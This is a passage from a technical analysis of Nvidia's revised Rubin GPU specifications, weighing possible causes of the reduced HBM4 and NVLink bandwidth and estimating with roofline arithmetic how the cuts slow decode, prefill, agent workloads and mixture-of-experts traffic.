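Nvidia's own chip may be the limit, because a fast memory stack is of little use if the GPU misreads its signals. The memory supplier makes the circuits at one end of the connection, but those at the other end are part of the GPU, and the signal also has to cross the wiring inside Nvidia's package. At 10.7 Gb/s, the receiving circuit has about 93 trillionths of a second to detect whether each bit is a one or a zero. At 9.375 Gb/s, it has about 107 trillionths.

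Olšan suspects Nvidia's silicon because the same revision also cut NVLink's bandwidth. Memory suppliers have no part in NVLink, but a weakness in Nvidia's design, or in the TSMC manufacturing process it uses, could explain both reductions. Olšan presents this as one possibility and allows that the memory makers could be responsible for the memory reduction.

The argument is weaker than it looks because NVLink's circuits are on a separate piece of silicon and send signals over much longer distances through the rack. The two kinds of connection could easily have different problems. Nvidia may also have updated both figures at once simply because it was revising the specification sheet.

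Samsung's announcement is better evidence for a limit in the GPU. If Samsung ships stacks that run at 11.7 Gb/s and Nvidia runs them at 9.375 Gb/s, something other than those stacks is limiting their speed. But the limit could come from SK hynix's slower stacks instead of the GPU if Nvidia set one speed for both suppliers' memory.

The GPU's unchanged calculating speed doesn't help decide between them, because it shows only that the arithmetic circuits reach their rated performance. The memory interface uses different circuits, which could still fall short.

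Engineers could test this directly by fitting a GPU with only Samsung's memory and raising the pin speed until errors appeared. If errors began just above 9.4 Gb/s, the GPU or its package would be the likely limit. If the memory ran well at 10.7 Gb/s, the supply of fast stacks would be the better explanation. Nvidia has almost certainly run a similar test but has not published the results, so a limit in the interface remains conjecture.

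### Power and heat

Moving data faster takes more power, and most of that power turns into heat. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away faster when the chip is hot, so the charges have to be refreshed more often. This leaves less time for reading and writing.

Rubin GPUs produce a lot of heat. Each can draw up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell, according to Chu and colleagues. Customers can choose between two default settings, 2,300 watts for maximum performance and 1,800 for efficiency, or set their own limit.

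Nvidia also reportedly had trouble with the cooling parts. According to rumors that Mujtaba collected, it replaced a two-piece heat spreader, the metal lid that carries heat away from the chips, with a single piece because the original warped in volume production. It also reportedly changed the heat-conducting material under the lid from a mixture of indium and graphite to graphite alone because the mixture was unstable. If the replacements carry heat away less well, the memory might have to run more slowly, but nobody in these reports makes that connection, and Mujtaba expected Nvidia to fix the problems.

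Tom's Hardware links higher pin speeds to heat and extra strain on the base die. TrendForce listed excessive power consumption among the reasons Nvidia might give up the faster memory. These are reasons to expect a problem, but they aren't evidence that it occurred.

Nvidia did not lower the GPU's rated calculating speed. One might expect it to have done so if heat were the main limit, since the GPU's main dies are beside the memory and also produce heat. Nvidia also lists a single memory bandwidth for the GPU, even though its power settings differ by 500 watts. It may have chosen a speed that works in the hottest permitted conditions, in which case a cooler GPU could run its memory faster.

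Memory errors that appeared at 2,300 watts but not at 1,800 would support the heat explanation, so measurements at both power settings would be useful. Without them, heat is a plausible contributor, and perhaps a good candidate for the unexplained drop from 20 to 19.2 TB/s.

### A target aimed at a competitor

Nvidia set a target that left so little room for error because it was competing with AMD. TrendForce and Chu et al. both report that Nvidia asked for faster memory in response to AMD, whose MI455X has twelve HBM4 stacks to Rubin's eight. With fewer stacks, Nvidia could compete on bandwidth only by running each connection faster.

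SemiAnalysis had earlier linked AMD's plans to an increase in Rubin's power limit as well, according to TweakTown's *AMD's next-gen Instinct MI450X 'forced' NVIDIA to increase TGP, memory bandwidth*. If so, Nvidia raised both memory bandwidth and the power limit for the same reason.

Named research firms say Nvidia raised its memory bandwidth target to compete with AMD, but Nvidia has not confirmed this. Nvidia also had a technical reason to want faster memory regardless of AMD, because it helps the GPU run large models. If Nvidia's internal plans called for 22 TB/s before AMD's design was known, that would be evidence against the competitive explanation. The published history suggests that competition did play a role, since Nvidia announced only 13 TB/s in March 2025.

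Nvidia most likely raised its memory speed requirement to stay ahead of AMD, then found that its suppliers, SK hynix in particular, could not make enough stacks that met it. This explains the drop from 22 to about 20 TB/s well, though the GPU's interface, heat or ordinary caution could account for part of it.

### Why a memory shortage is a different problem

Nvidia reportedly reduced other memory specifications during 2026, but most of those reductions concern capacity, and a shortage that explains them may not explain the cut in bandwidth. When memory is scarce, a manufacturer can install fewer gigabytes in each product and make more products from the same supply, but the memory in each one can still run as fast as before.

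A stack of eight HBM chips holds a third less data than a stack of twelve, but both have 2,048 data connections, so they have the same bandwidth at the same pin speed. Using fewer chips per stack therefore saves memory without reducing bandwidth. Lowering the pin speed doesn't save any memory.

The revision lowered the NVL72's memory bandwidth but not its capacity, so Nvidia still has to buy the same amount of HBM4 for each rack. A simple shortage of memory chips would more likely have led Nvidia to cut capacity and keep the bandwidth.

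The reported cut to the Vera CPU's memory was a response to a shortage of a different type of memory, LPDDR5X, a low-power kind also used in phones and laptops. Zafar (2026), in *NVIDIA Trims Vera Rubin Memory*, relays a forecast by the brokerage GF Securities that Nvidia would replace the CPU's 192 GB modules with 96 GB ones. A rack has 36 CPUs with eight modules each, so its total LPDDR5X would fall from about 55 TB to 28 TB.

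GF Securities correctly expected the rack's HBM4 capacity to stay the same. Nvidia now lists the CPU memory as "up to" a given figure, which would allow for racks with smaller modules. At most, this shows that Nvidia was willing to change Rubin's specifications when parts became scarce or expensive. It is little evidence of how fast an HBM4 stack can run.

Rubin Ultra, the more powerful GPU Nvidia plans to release in the second half of 2027, is more relevant because it also uses high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia announced it with 1 TB of HBM4E, an improved version of HBM4. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* relayed a report by The Information that some test versions had only 192 or 256 GB. Nvidia was also testing ordinary HBM4 and designs with fewer stacks because it was worried about supply.

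The drop of about 80%, from 1 TB to 192 GB, compares the original plan with the smallest test version. 권 (2026) reported in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* that Nvidia had tried at least three versions and had not chosen a final specification. The GPU's design may also have changed. Mujtaba reported that Nvidia was splitting a package with four processor dies and sixteen memory stacks into two smaller ones. If that report is correct, a fairer starting point is 512 GB, half the memory of the original package.

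The test capacities also fit a design that keeps its bandwidth. Eight stacks of eight 3 GB chips would hold 192 GB, or 256 GB with 4 GB chips. Such a GPU would have as many data connections as today's Rubin. Other combinations could give the same totals, including six larger stacks for 192 GB, so the capacities don't prove that Nvidia chose this arrangement.

Later reporting supports the same explanation. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, wrote in September that Nvidia was moving from stacks of twelve chips to stacks of eight and putting more emphasis on using bandwidth efficiently. A company trying to economize on memory chips while protecting speed would make these changes.

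Still, a shortage can make a speed problem worse. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, describes an HBM shortage severe enough to strengthen suppliers' bargaining position. When suppliers have already sold everything they can make, Nvidia can't replace the slow stacks it rejects and has to build fewer GPUs, which gives it a reason to accept slower memory. The Rubin Ultra reports support this indirectly, since they show a tight market for the same kind of memory from the same few suppliers.

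The NVL8 seems to have both slower memory and, probably, one stack fewer per GPU. Leaving one stack off each of seven GPUs saves enough stacks for an eighth such GPU. It could also let Nvidia sell GPUs in which one stack, or the connection to it, turned out to be faulty after assembly. Chipmakers often sell partly defective chips, but there is no direct evidence that Nvidia is doing so here.

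## Estimating the effect of slower memory on running models

Nvidia lowered the memory bandwidth from 22 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s, which makes some of the work of running a model take almost 15% longer and doesn't slow the rest. A short calculation is enough to tell which work is affected.

### The roofline method

To do a piece of work, a GPU has to move data in from memory and calculate with it. It can do both at once, fetching the next block of weights while it multiplies the current one, so the slower activity sets the pace:

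time ≥ the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (calculations ÷ compute rate)

Engineers call this the roofline model because a graph of attainable speed slopes upward where memory is the limit, then runs flat where compute is. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025), which proposes a way to generate several tokens per pass, applies the rule in a few lines of code that calculate the memory time and the compute time and keep the larger one.

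The result is a minimum time because real programs also spend time starting operations and waiting for other GPUs, and they rarely get the full rated bandwidth.

The compute and memory limits are equal at the balance point, which is the compute rate divided by the bandwidth. For a Rubin GPU at 35 PFLOPS, the cut from 22 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s raises the balance point from about 1,590 calculations per byte to about 1,820. Work that does fewer than 1,590 calculations per byte was already memory-bound, so its speed falls in proportion to the bandwidth. Work that does more than 1,820 is compute-bound at either bandwidth and doesn't slow down. Between those values, work switches from compute-bound to memory-bound and slows by less than the full proportion. For example, a job with 1,700 calculations per byte takes about 7% longer.

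The balance point depends on the number format, because the GPU calculates faster with shorter numbers. These are the values for the dense compute ratings on Nvidia's current page:

| Number format | Dense compute per GPU | Balance point at 22 TB/s | Balance point at 19.2 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 35 PFLOPS | 1,590 | 1,820 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 17.5 PFLOPS | 795 | 911 |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 4 PFLOPS | 182 | 208 |

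Using the sparse NVFP4 rating of 50 PFLOPS would move the balance point from 2,270 to 2,600. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that this rating assumes the chip keeps two of the intermediate values in every group of four, sets the others to zero and skips the arithmetic for them. They write that Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy and that an early test by CoreWeave doesn't appear to have used this method. The dense rating is therefore safer for planning. The choice hardly matters for decode, which is usually far below both balance points.

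### One decode step at each speed

Suppose a GPU has to read 200 GB of weights and stored context for each decode step. This takes at least 9.1 milliseconds (ms) at 22 TB/s and at least 10.4 ms at 19.2 TB/s, so the slower memory lowers the maximum from 110 to 96 steps per second. In ordinary decoding, each step gives every user in the batch one token, so each user receives at most 96 tokens per second.

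The arithmetic is a negligible part of this time. At four calculations per byte, 200 GB requires 800 billion calculations, which take about 0.02 ms at 35 PFLOPS.

The 12.7% cut in bandwidth makes the step take 14.6% longer, because time is bytes divided by bandwidth. When bandwidth falls to 0.873 of its old value, time grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.873, or 1.146. The wait for each token therefore grows by 14.6%, while tokens per second fall by the same 12.7% as bandwidth.

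The eight-GPU server loses much more. ServerNews and others report a total bandwidth that works out to 16.25 TB/s per GPU, less than the 16.8 TB/s that seven full-speed memory stacks would provide.

| GPU | Bandwidth | Time to read 200 GB | Steps per second | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June specification, either system | 22 TB/s | 9.1 ms | 110 | |
| NVL72, revised | 19.2 TB/s | 10.4 ms | 96 | 14.6% |
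| NVL8, seven full-speed stacks | 16.8 TB/s | 11.9 ms | 84 | 31% |
| NVL8, reported total taken as exact | 16.25 TB/s | 12.3 ms | 81 | 35% |

Even this understates how much a busy NVL8 could lose, because the server also has less memory capacity. Operators fill the memory left after loading the weights with users' KV caches, so a server with less memory can process fewer conversations per step.

A model with a trillion four-bit weights, split across eight GPUs, takes up 62.5 GB on each. That leaves about 225 GB for caches on the rack's 288 GB GPU and about 190 GB, or 16% less, on the NVL8's 252 GB GPU. The NVL8's GPU has seven memory stacks instead of eight, which reduces capacity and bandwidth in the same proportion, so both GPUs take 15 ms to read their full memory. When memory is full, a step therefore takes the same time on both, but the NVL8's GPU produces 16% fewer tokens per step.

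The NVL8's total output in this example is about 27% lower than under the June specification. The same calculation gives a 12.7% loss for a GPU in the NVL72. A model twice as large would leave less room for caches and raise the NVL8's loss to 32%. The reduced capacity would not affect a service that never fills its memory, though the reduced bandwidth still would.

### When memory is the limit only part of the time

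Few programs wait for memory all the time. Let f be the share of the original running time during which memory was the limit. Only that share gets longer:

new time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + 1.146 × f = 1 + 0.146 × f

If f is 0.6, a job that took 100 seconds spent 60 of them on memory. Those 60 seconds become about 69 and the other 40 don't change, so the job takes 8.8% longer and its throughput falls by about 8%. On the NVL8, the same job would take 19 to 21% longer.

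In this formula, f is the share for a GPU with 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which customers mostly can't test. Measuring a production GPU gives the share at 19.2 TB/s instead. If that share is 0.6, the job takes 8.3% longer than it would have at 22 TB/s, so using the measured share as f barely changes the estimate.

The formula also assumes that memory-bound periods don't overlap with the others. Delays from traffic between GPUs count toward the part that memory speed doesn't affect, although the slower NVLink can lengthen them separately. Using the formula requires an estimate of f for the given kind of work.

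### Decode in small batches

When a GPU serves only a few users, nearly all the bytes it reads are weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts single-token decode at one or two calculations per byte. Those figures match 16-bit and 8-bit weights respectively, and 4-bit weights raise the figure to four. Each figure is at most 1/200 of the balance point for its format, so the roofline estimate gives the full 14.6%.

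Measurements on older GPUs suggest that the real loss can be much smaller. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs, with one user at a time, and compared the times with the roofline minimum. On the L4, a small GPU with 0.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 81% of the speed that the GPU's memory allowed. On the H100, a data-center GPU with 3.35 TB/s, it reached 27%, taking 14.8 ms per step compared with a minimum of 3.9 ms.

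Chen attributes the gap to launch overhead. A step consists of many small operations, and the time the CPU takes to start each one doesn't depend on the speed of the GPU's memory. To test this, Chen recorded the whole sequence once and had the GPU replay it without separate launches. The H100 ran 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times. So launch overhead does slow both GPUs, and it slows the faster one more. But the H100 still needed 11.8 ms, three times its minimum, so launch overhead doesn't explain most of the gap.

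If memory accounted for only 27% of a small model's running time on a Rubin GPU, the revision would slow the model by about 4%. The slowdown might be even smaller, because Rubin's memory is almost six times as fast as the H100's, so fixed delays would take up a larger share of each step.

Chen's tests differ from most of the work customers buy Rubin for, though. They used standard PyTorch software, and Chen notes that production serving systems already use the replay technique on GPUs of the H100's class. Large models also read far more data per step. A few milliseconds of overhead account for most of the step time when reading from memory takes 4 ms, but a smaller share when it takes 10 ms. A large model on well-tuned software should lose most of the 14.6%, and a small model with a single user perhaps less than half of it.

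Operators can also reduce the number of bytes read from memory. Ibarra and colleagues describe a new Rubin format that stores each weight as a three-bit index into a small table of values, using 3.125 bits per weight in total. They calculate that the 2.8 trillion weights of the model Kimi K3 would take up about 1,094 GB in this format, compared with 1,488 GB in a common four-bit format. With 26% less data to read, a step limited by the time it takes to read weights would be faster in the new format at 19.2 TB/s than in the four-bit format at 22 TB/s.

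The new format would have helped just as much with the faster memory, so it does not make up for the lost bandwidth. It also does not help with the stored context, and its multiplication runs at the slower FP8 rate. Its accuracy will depend on how well engineers convert each model.

### Decode in large batches with long contexts

In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, each additional user in a batch adds about four calculations per byte of four-bit weights. The weight calculations therefore now reach the balance point at about 455 users per batch, up from about 400.

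Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. If each token goes to one in 32 experts, each expert processes only a thirty-second of the batch, and the balance point rises to about 14,600 users, or roughly 200 per GPU in an NVL72. A busy service with short conversations could serve that many at once, but with long conversations the caches would fill the memory first.

Batching does almost nothing for the caches themselves. Chen gives the formula for the amount the GPU has to read per step for one conversation:

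cache bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

A head is one of several parallel parts of attention, the operation through which a model uses earlier tokens. The GPU stores the results of the KV heads as two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which is why the formula has a factor of 2. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 KV heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, its cache grows by about 131 kilobytes per token.

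With 64 conversations of 16,384 tokens each, the caches take up 137 GB and the weights 16 GB. A Rubin GPU would need at least 7.0 ms to read both at 22 TB/s and 8.0 ms at 19.2 TB/s. The calculations would take about 0.4 ms, even at the slow 16-bit rate. Reading memory takes so much longer than the calculations that f is close to 1, and speed falls by nearly the same percentage as bandwidth. Fixed overheads also matter less than they do for one user because each step takes longer.

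*Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) supports this with direct measurements of an H100's activity as it ran four models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights. One of them, OPT-2.7B, produced 225 tokens per second for a single request and 7,607 with a batch of 256, which is 34 times as many tokens for 256 times as many requests.

Recasens and colleagues found that large batches saturate memory bandwidth, although engineers had commonly assumed that they run out of computing power. The number of calculations per byte in attention hardly rose with batch size, and in every model they tested, the GPU spent more than half of its attention cycles waiting for data.

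Those models are small and fairly old, and newer designs reuse each stored number more. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share each cache entry, which raises attention from about one calculation per byte to four, still far below the 16-bit balance point of 208. A design with 128 heads sharing each entry would do about 128 calculations per byte, close enough to 208 for compute and other overheads to start masking some of the loss from slower memory.

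*SLIM* (2026) predicts that the attention bottleneck will persist on future chips unless memory gets much faster or models read less stored context. It evaluates the same batching tool as Recasens and colleagues, also on OPT models, so it adds little independent evidence. The forecast is convincing mainly because the ratio depends on the design of attention rather than on any particular GPU.

Methods that produce several tokens per pass reduce the time that slower memory adds to each token. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* uses a calculation in which the GPU reads the same amount of cache regardless of how many tokens it processes at once for each conversation. If a pass yields four usable tokens instead of one, the GPU reads the cache once for all four. Each pass still takes up to 14.6% longer than it would have at the old memory speed, but the extra time per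 token is about a quarter of what it would be with one token per pass.

### Prefill

Slower memory does not slow the processing of most prompts. A dense model with four-bit weights does about 16,000 calculations per byte of weights on a 4,000-token prompt, nearly nine times the new balance point, so the slower memory still delivers weights fast enough to keep the GPU calculating the whole time. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for AI, estimates that the model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per calculation in decode as in prefill.

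Short prompts are an exception. Processing a 200-token prompt alone takes only about 800 calculations per byte read from memory, so prefill slows down by nearly as much as decode. But prefill for such a prompt is so quick that few users would notice the slowdown.

Mixture-of-experts models are a more important exception. If each token of that 4,000-token prompt goes to one expert in 32, the average expert processes 125 tokens and does about 500 calculations per byte, well below the balance point. This is probably why *FengHuang* reports that sparser models, which use a smaller part of their weights for each token, have been pushing prefill toward the memory limit. An operator can avoid this by processing several prompts together. Four prompts of that length exceed the 14,600 tokens needed to reach the balance point, so a busy service should lose little in prefill, though a quiet one could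 lose more.

In the tests by Recasens and colleagues, requests averaged 161 input tokens and 338 output tokens, as in a short chat, and prefill took less than 5% of the running time for OPT-2.7B. Prefill would therefore barely reduce the slowdown for a chat service of that kind. A document service that spends 70% of its time on compute-bound prefill is limited by memory bandwidth for at most 30% of its time (f ≤ 0.3), so it would run no more than 4.4% slower.

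### Agents whose context keeps growing

An AI coding agent calls a model, runs a command, adds the result to its context and calls the model again, often hundreds of times. The cache grows with every turn, which increases the share of time that depends on memory speed.

Suppose a single agent runs on Llama-3.1-8B, and its context grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens over a task. The GPU reads 17 GB per step at the start and 33 GB at the end. If each step also has a fixed overhead of 1 ms, an illustrative figure, memory reads initially take 44% of the step time before the revision (f = 0.44), and the revision makes each step 6.4% longer. By the end of the task, f is 0.60 and the increase is 8.7%. The increase keeps rising with the context but can't exceed 14.6%.

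Some services will have much longer contexts than that. The performance projections on Nvidia's page assume 32,000 cached tokens for a free service and 400,000 for the two most expensive tiers. At 131 kilobytes per token, a single 400,000-token conversation would need a 52 GB cache.

Slower memory can also slow prefill for agents. The earlier turns are already cached, so the GPU processes only the new text, which might be a 300-token error message. Prefill on such a short prompt is memory-bound unless the operator batches it with others. The GPU also has to read the long stored context from memory.

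However, an agent spends part of its time waiting for tests to run or web pages to load, and GPU memory doesn't affect how long it waits. If the model is running for half of the task and memory bandwidth limits its speed for 90% of that time, f for the whole task is 0.45 and the task takes 6.6% longer. The GPU's operator would still see a larger slowdown, because the GPU serves other agents while this one waits.

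Ibarra and colleagues expect long, multi-turn work such as agentic coding to benefit more from Rubin than simple tests suggest, because the GPU has larger and faster memory. CoreWeave's test couldn't confirm this because it used single exchanges of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. If they are right, the revision could also hurt agentic work more than the work in that test. But their expectation is a forecast from the hardware's design, as are the estimates above.

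The missing capacity in the NVL8 may hurt agents more than the missing bandwidth. At 131 kilobytes of cache per token, the missing 36 GB would hold about 275,000 tokens of context on each GPU. When the caches no longer fit, the system has to fetch them from slower storage or recompute them.

### Common errors

A common mistake is to compare rated bandwidth with measured bandwidth. *RooflineBench* (2026), a tool for testing models on local devices, uses measured bandwidth. Either figure works if both sides of the comparison use it. Suppose a program gets 85% of the rated speed, which would be 18.7 TB/s before the revision and 16.3 TB/s after. Comparing the measured 16.3 with the originally rated 22 gives a loss of 26%, twice the real 13%. Coincidentally, 26% is also the widely reported figure for the NVL8, so the wrong result can look like a confirmation.

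The share of rated bandwidth that a program achieves can also change with the rated speed. Chen found lower shares on GPUs with faster memory. A program that could not use the full 22 TB/s might use a larger share of 19.2 TB/s, and would then lose less than 12.7% of its actual bandwidth.

Comparing sparse compute figures with dense ones is misleading. With 50 sparse PFLOPS for the old specification and 35 dense PFLOPS for the new one, the balance point seems to fall from 2,270 to 1,820, although it actually rose. Nvidia's own material makes this mistake easy. One chart in its June datasheet compares an NVL8 using sparse NVFP4 with an older B200 server using dense NVFP4, and Nvidia discloses the difference only in the small print.

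Nvidia's rounded totals for the NVL72 rack show an 11.4% drop in memory bandwidth, which would make memory-bound work take 13% longer. That figure doesn't apply to the NVL8, where the same work takes 31 to 35% longer, and possibly more if the server was going to run with its memory full.

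## Working out what slower NVLink costs

NVLink now has five sixths of its original bandwidth, so a transfer that fills the connection takes 20% longer. That is a bigger increase than the almost 15% for reading memory, but it applies only while GPUs are waiting for data from each other. A model that fits on one GPU doesn't use NVLink, so the slower connection doesn't affect it.

### How NVLink 6 carries data

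An NVLink signal travels over a lane, which is a pair of copper conductors with equal and opposite voltages. Finn explains in *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that* that a circuit at each end, called a SerDes, turns the wide, slower streams of data inside the chip into one very fast signal. Each tick of the signal lasts less than ten trillionths of a second and carries two bits, because it has one of four voltage levels.

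On Blackwell, each lane carried data in only one direction. Doubling the bandwidth with one-way lanes would have taken about ten thousand copper cables at the back of the rack instead of five thousand. Chu and colleagues report that five thousand had already caused reliability problems. Nvidia kept the number of cables the same and made every lane carry data in both directions at once.

The voltage at each end of a lane is therefore the sum of the incoming signal and the chip's own outgoing one. The receiver subtracts a copy of the outgoing signal, which leaves the incoming one. The copy has to line up with the original to within a fraction of a tick, or the link can fail. Gigabit Ethernet has used this method since 1999, but Finn notes that its ticks are nearly a thousand times longer.

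Under the original specification, a lane carries 200 Gb/s in each direction, and two lanes form a 400 Gb/s link. Each GPU has 36 links, one to each of the rack's 36 switch chips, and reaches full speed by spreading its data over all of them. That makes 72 lanes per GPU, or 5,184 for the rack's 72 GPUs. *EP31. Vera Rubin AI network簡介*, a Chinese-language introduction to the rack's network, gives the same number of copper cables.

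The same introduction shows how Nvidia arrived at the old bandwidth:

36 links × 400 Gb/s × 2 directions ÷ 8 bits per byte = 3,600 GB/s, or 3.6 TB/s

Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 becomes the backbone of Rubin rack scale AI architecture* also labels the 3.6 TB/s as bidirectional. Counted the same way, the new 3.0 TB/s is 1.5 TB/s in each direction per GPU.

A GPU can use all 19.2 TB/s of its memory bandwidth for reading, but it can receive data from other GPUs at only 1.5 TB/s, so it reads its own memory almost thirteen times as fast. Dividing 19.2 by 3.0 gives a ratio of about six, which is too low because the 3.0 TB/s counts both sending and receiving.

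### What could have reduced it by a sixth

Nvidia hasn't given a cause for the NVLink cut, and the statement TecStudio relayed doesn't address it separately from the memory cut. HardverFokusz and ServerNews report the numbers without an explanation. Several changes would leave exactly five sixths of the original bandwidth, so the ratio alone can't show which one Nvidia made.

Nvidia may have reduced the number of active links per GPU from 36 to 30, each still running at 400 Gb/s. The other six could be spares, so a rack would still meet its specification if a few cables failed. That would be sensible given the trouble with Blackwell's cables.

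But 30 links per GPU would fit the switch layouts awkwardly. The eight-GPU server has four switch chips, so each GPU's 36 links divide into nine per switch, while 30 would divide into seven and a half. In the rack, six switches would be unused if every GPU dropped the same six links.

Nvidia doesn't seem to have removed those switches. It still counts 216 chips outside the superchips, which is exactly the total of 144 network adapters, 36 NVLink switches and the 36 dies in 18 BlueField-4 processors, which have two dies each according to Chu and colleagues.

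The other simple possibility is that all 36 links are active but slower, at about 333 Gb/s, or 167 Gb/s per lane. Each tick would last 20% longer, which would make it easier to line up the copy of the outgoing signal. Copper also weakens a signal less at lower frequencies. Finn says ordinary copper cable reaches about a meter at 200 Gb/s, and Chu and colleagues say Nvidia's signals have to travel at least that far, so the original design had little room for error.

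A lane speed of 167 Gb/s would be unusual, since recent NVLink generations have run at 50, 100 and 200 Gb/s. But the lanes only have to work with Nvidia's own chips, and the first generation ran at 20 Gb/s, so an unusual speed is not a major obstacle.

Olšan also thinks Nvidia lowered the signal speed, and he blames the GPU's own circuits. He argues that bad wiring would be no reason to lower the chip's specification, because Nvidia could fix the wiring with shorter connections or better materials. But that would be harder than he suggests, because 72 GPUs in the rack have to reach the same switches, so the connections can't be made much shorter. Chu and colleagues report that the switch boards already have 32 layers and use expensive low-loss materials, because two-way signaling tolerates much less signal loss.

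The eight-GPU server is better evidence for Olšan's view. It doesn't have the rack's long copper cables, yet its NVLink bandwidth also fell by a sixth. If the cables were the only problem, Nvidia could have left the server at the original speed. But Nvidia may have wanted a single speed for every Rubin product, which would be simpler to test and support.

Nvidia may also have changed what each signal contains. Finn writes that links of this type get roughly one bit in ten thousand wrong before correction, so they send extra bits that let the receiver repair the errors. If the error rate was higher than planned, Nvidia may have had to use more of each lane's capacity for these extra bits. This would fit its remark about what the system "sustains", but no report describes such a change.

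A lower lane speed seems the most natural explanation because it fits the rack and the server equally well, but it is still a guess. The operator of a production rack could probably settle the question, since Nvidia's management software lists the active links and their speeds. Thirty links at 50 GB/s in each direction would mean Nvidia had switched some off, while 36 at about 42 GB/s would mean a lower lane speed. If the software listed 36 links at 50 GB/s but transfers never exceeded 1.5 TB/s, the likely cause would be error correction or some other overhead.

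### Why the faster network doesn't compensate

Nvidia is very unlikely to have raised scale-out bandwidth by moving capacity from NVLink to the network, because the two use different paths through the hardware. NVLink data leaves the GPU package at one end and goes to the switches at the back of the rack. Network data leaves at the other end, passes through the Vera CPU, and reaches the network adapters at the front of the tray over PCIe, a standard connection between components. The amounts also differ, since each GPU lost 0.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and gained only 0.05 TB/s of network bandwidth.

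The arithmetic suggests that the increase comes from counting the BlueField-4 processor in each tray. If so, it isn't meant for traffic between GPUs, because Nvidia's reference design uses BlueField-4 for the front-end network, which connects the rack to storage and users. Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace BlueField-4 with their own part or a plain ConnectX-9 adapter because it is expensive, so some buyers may not get the increase.

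CoreWeave's July test shows that some work depends little on the network outside the rack. Ibarra and colleagues note that the pre-production rack had no scale-out network, yet it ran DeepSeek-R1 with the experts spread across many GPUs. All the expert traffic went over NVLink.

### The traffic between experts

Mixture-of-experts models are among the workloads that *Vera Rubin NVL72* expects to benefit most from faster links, so they are a good place to look for losses. Suppose each GPU is processing 4,096 tokens, and each token consists of 7,168 values of one byte. The model sends every token to eight experts, and it has 58 layers that do this. These are the dimensions of DeepSeek-R1. Each GPU has to send:

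4,096 × 7,168 × 8 × 58 = 13.6 billion bytes, or 13.6 GB

This takes at least 7.6 ms at 1.8 TB/s and 9.1 ms at 1.5 TB/s. The calculation uses one-way bandwidth because each GPU receives tokens from the others while it sends its own.

The calculation assumes that every copy of a token leaves its GPU, that the traffic is spread evenly and that no calculation takes place during the transfer. It also leaves out the return of the experts' results. Changing these assumptions changes the answer a lot:

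| Case | Data sent per GPU | At 1.8 TB/s | At 1.5 TB/s | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to experts only | 13.6 GB | 7.6 ms | 9.1 ms | 1.5 ms |
| With results returned at two bytes per value | 40.9 GB | 22.7 ms | 27.2 ms | 4.5 ms |
| Tokens to experts only, eight GPUs, no duplicate copies | 7.9 GB | 4.4 ms | 5.3 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Tokens to experts only, 64 tokens per GPU | 0.21 GB | 0.12 ms | 0.14 ms | 0.02 ms |

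Returning the results matters most because software often sends them in a 16-bit format to preserve accuracy, which makes them twice the size of the original tokens.

The assumption that every copy leaves the GPU is nearly right for a full rack. If the model chose experts at random, a token's eight experts would be spread over about 7.5 other GPUs on average. In an eight-GPU server, several of the experts would share a GPU, and the software could send that GPU a single copy, so only about 4.6 copies per token would have to leave the original GPU.

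Uneven traffic slows the exchange further. If one GPU holds a popular expert and receives twice the average amount of data, that layer's exchange takes about twice as long, because the next layer usually needs all the results. Operators can reduce this delay by placing copies of popular experts on several GPUs.

How much the whole job slows down depends on how long the calculations take. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion weights per token, so 4,096 tokens require roughly 300 trillion calculations, not counting attention. If the GPU runs at half its dense four-bit rating, an illustrative rate, these take about 17 ms.

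If the GPU does all its communication, including returning results, separately from its calculation, the total time rises from 40 to about 44.5 ms, or 11%. If it overlaps them perfectly, the total equals the longer of the two and rises from 22.7 to 27.2 ms. Overlapping is much faster, but the total rises by the full 20% because it now depends only on communication time.

So slower NVLink could slow prefill the most, even though slower memory hardly affects it. An operator who expects a long-prompt service to be unaffected by the revision because it is compute-bound should check that assumption, especially if the model's experts are spread across the rack.

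During decode, by contrast, the slower NVLink adds about 0.07 ms per step to sending tokens and returning results, assuming 64 tokens per GPU and two bytes per value. That lengthens a step of about 10 ms by less than 1%, while the slower memory can lengthen it by nearly 15%.

Small messages also depend less on bandwidth and more on latency, the delay before the data arrives. On Blackwell, a GPU had to store the data, wait for confirmation and then set a flag to tell the receiver that the data was ready. Rubin replaces these steps with a counter that the transfer updates, according to a diagram that Mujtaba shows. Ibarra and colleagues call the resulting drop in latency "a huge deal". The revision shouldn't affect that drop much, so some decode traffic could still be considerably faster than a comparison of bandwidths suggests.

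For a job that loses time to both reductions, the effects add up:

new time ÷ old time = 1 + 0.146 × f + 0.2 × g

Here f is still the memory-bound share of the original time, and g is the share spent waiting for NVLink. A job with f = 0.6 and g = 0.1 takes about 10.8% longer, and only 2 percentage points of that come from NVLink.

### Training

Training adds a backward pass after the forward one. The GPUs work back through the layers to calculate gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight. Large training jobs divide this work in several ways at once, and how they divide it determines which connection carries the data.

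| What the GPUs divide | What they exchange | Usual connection |
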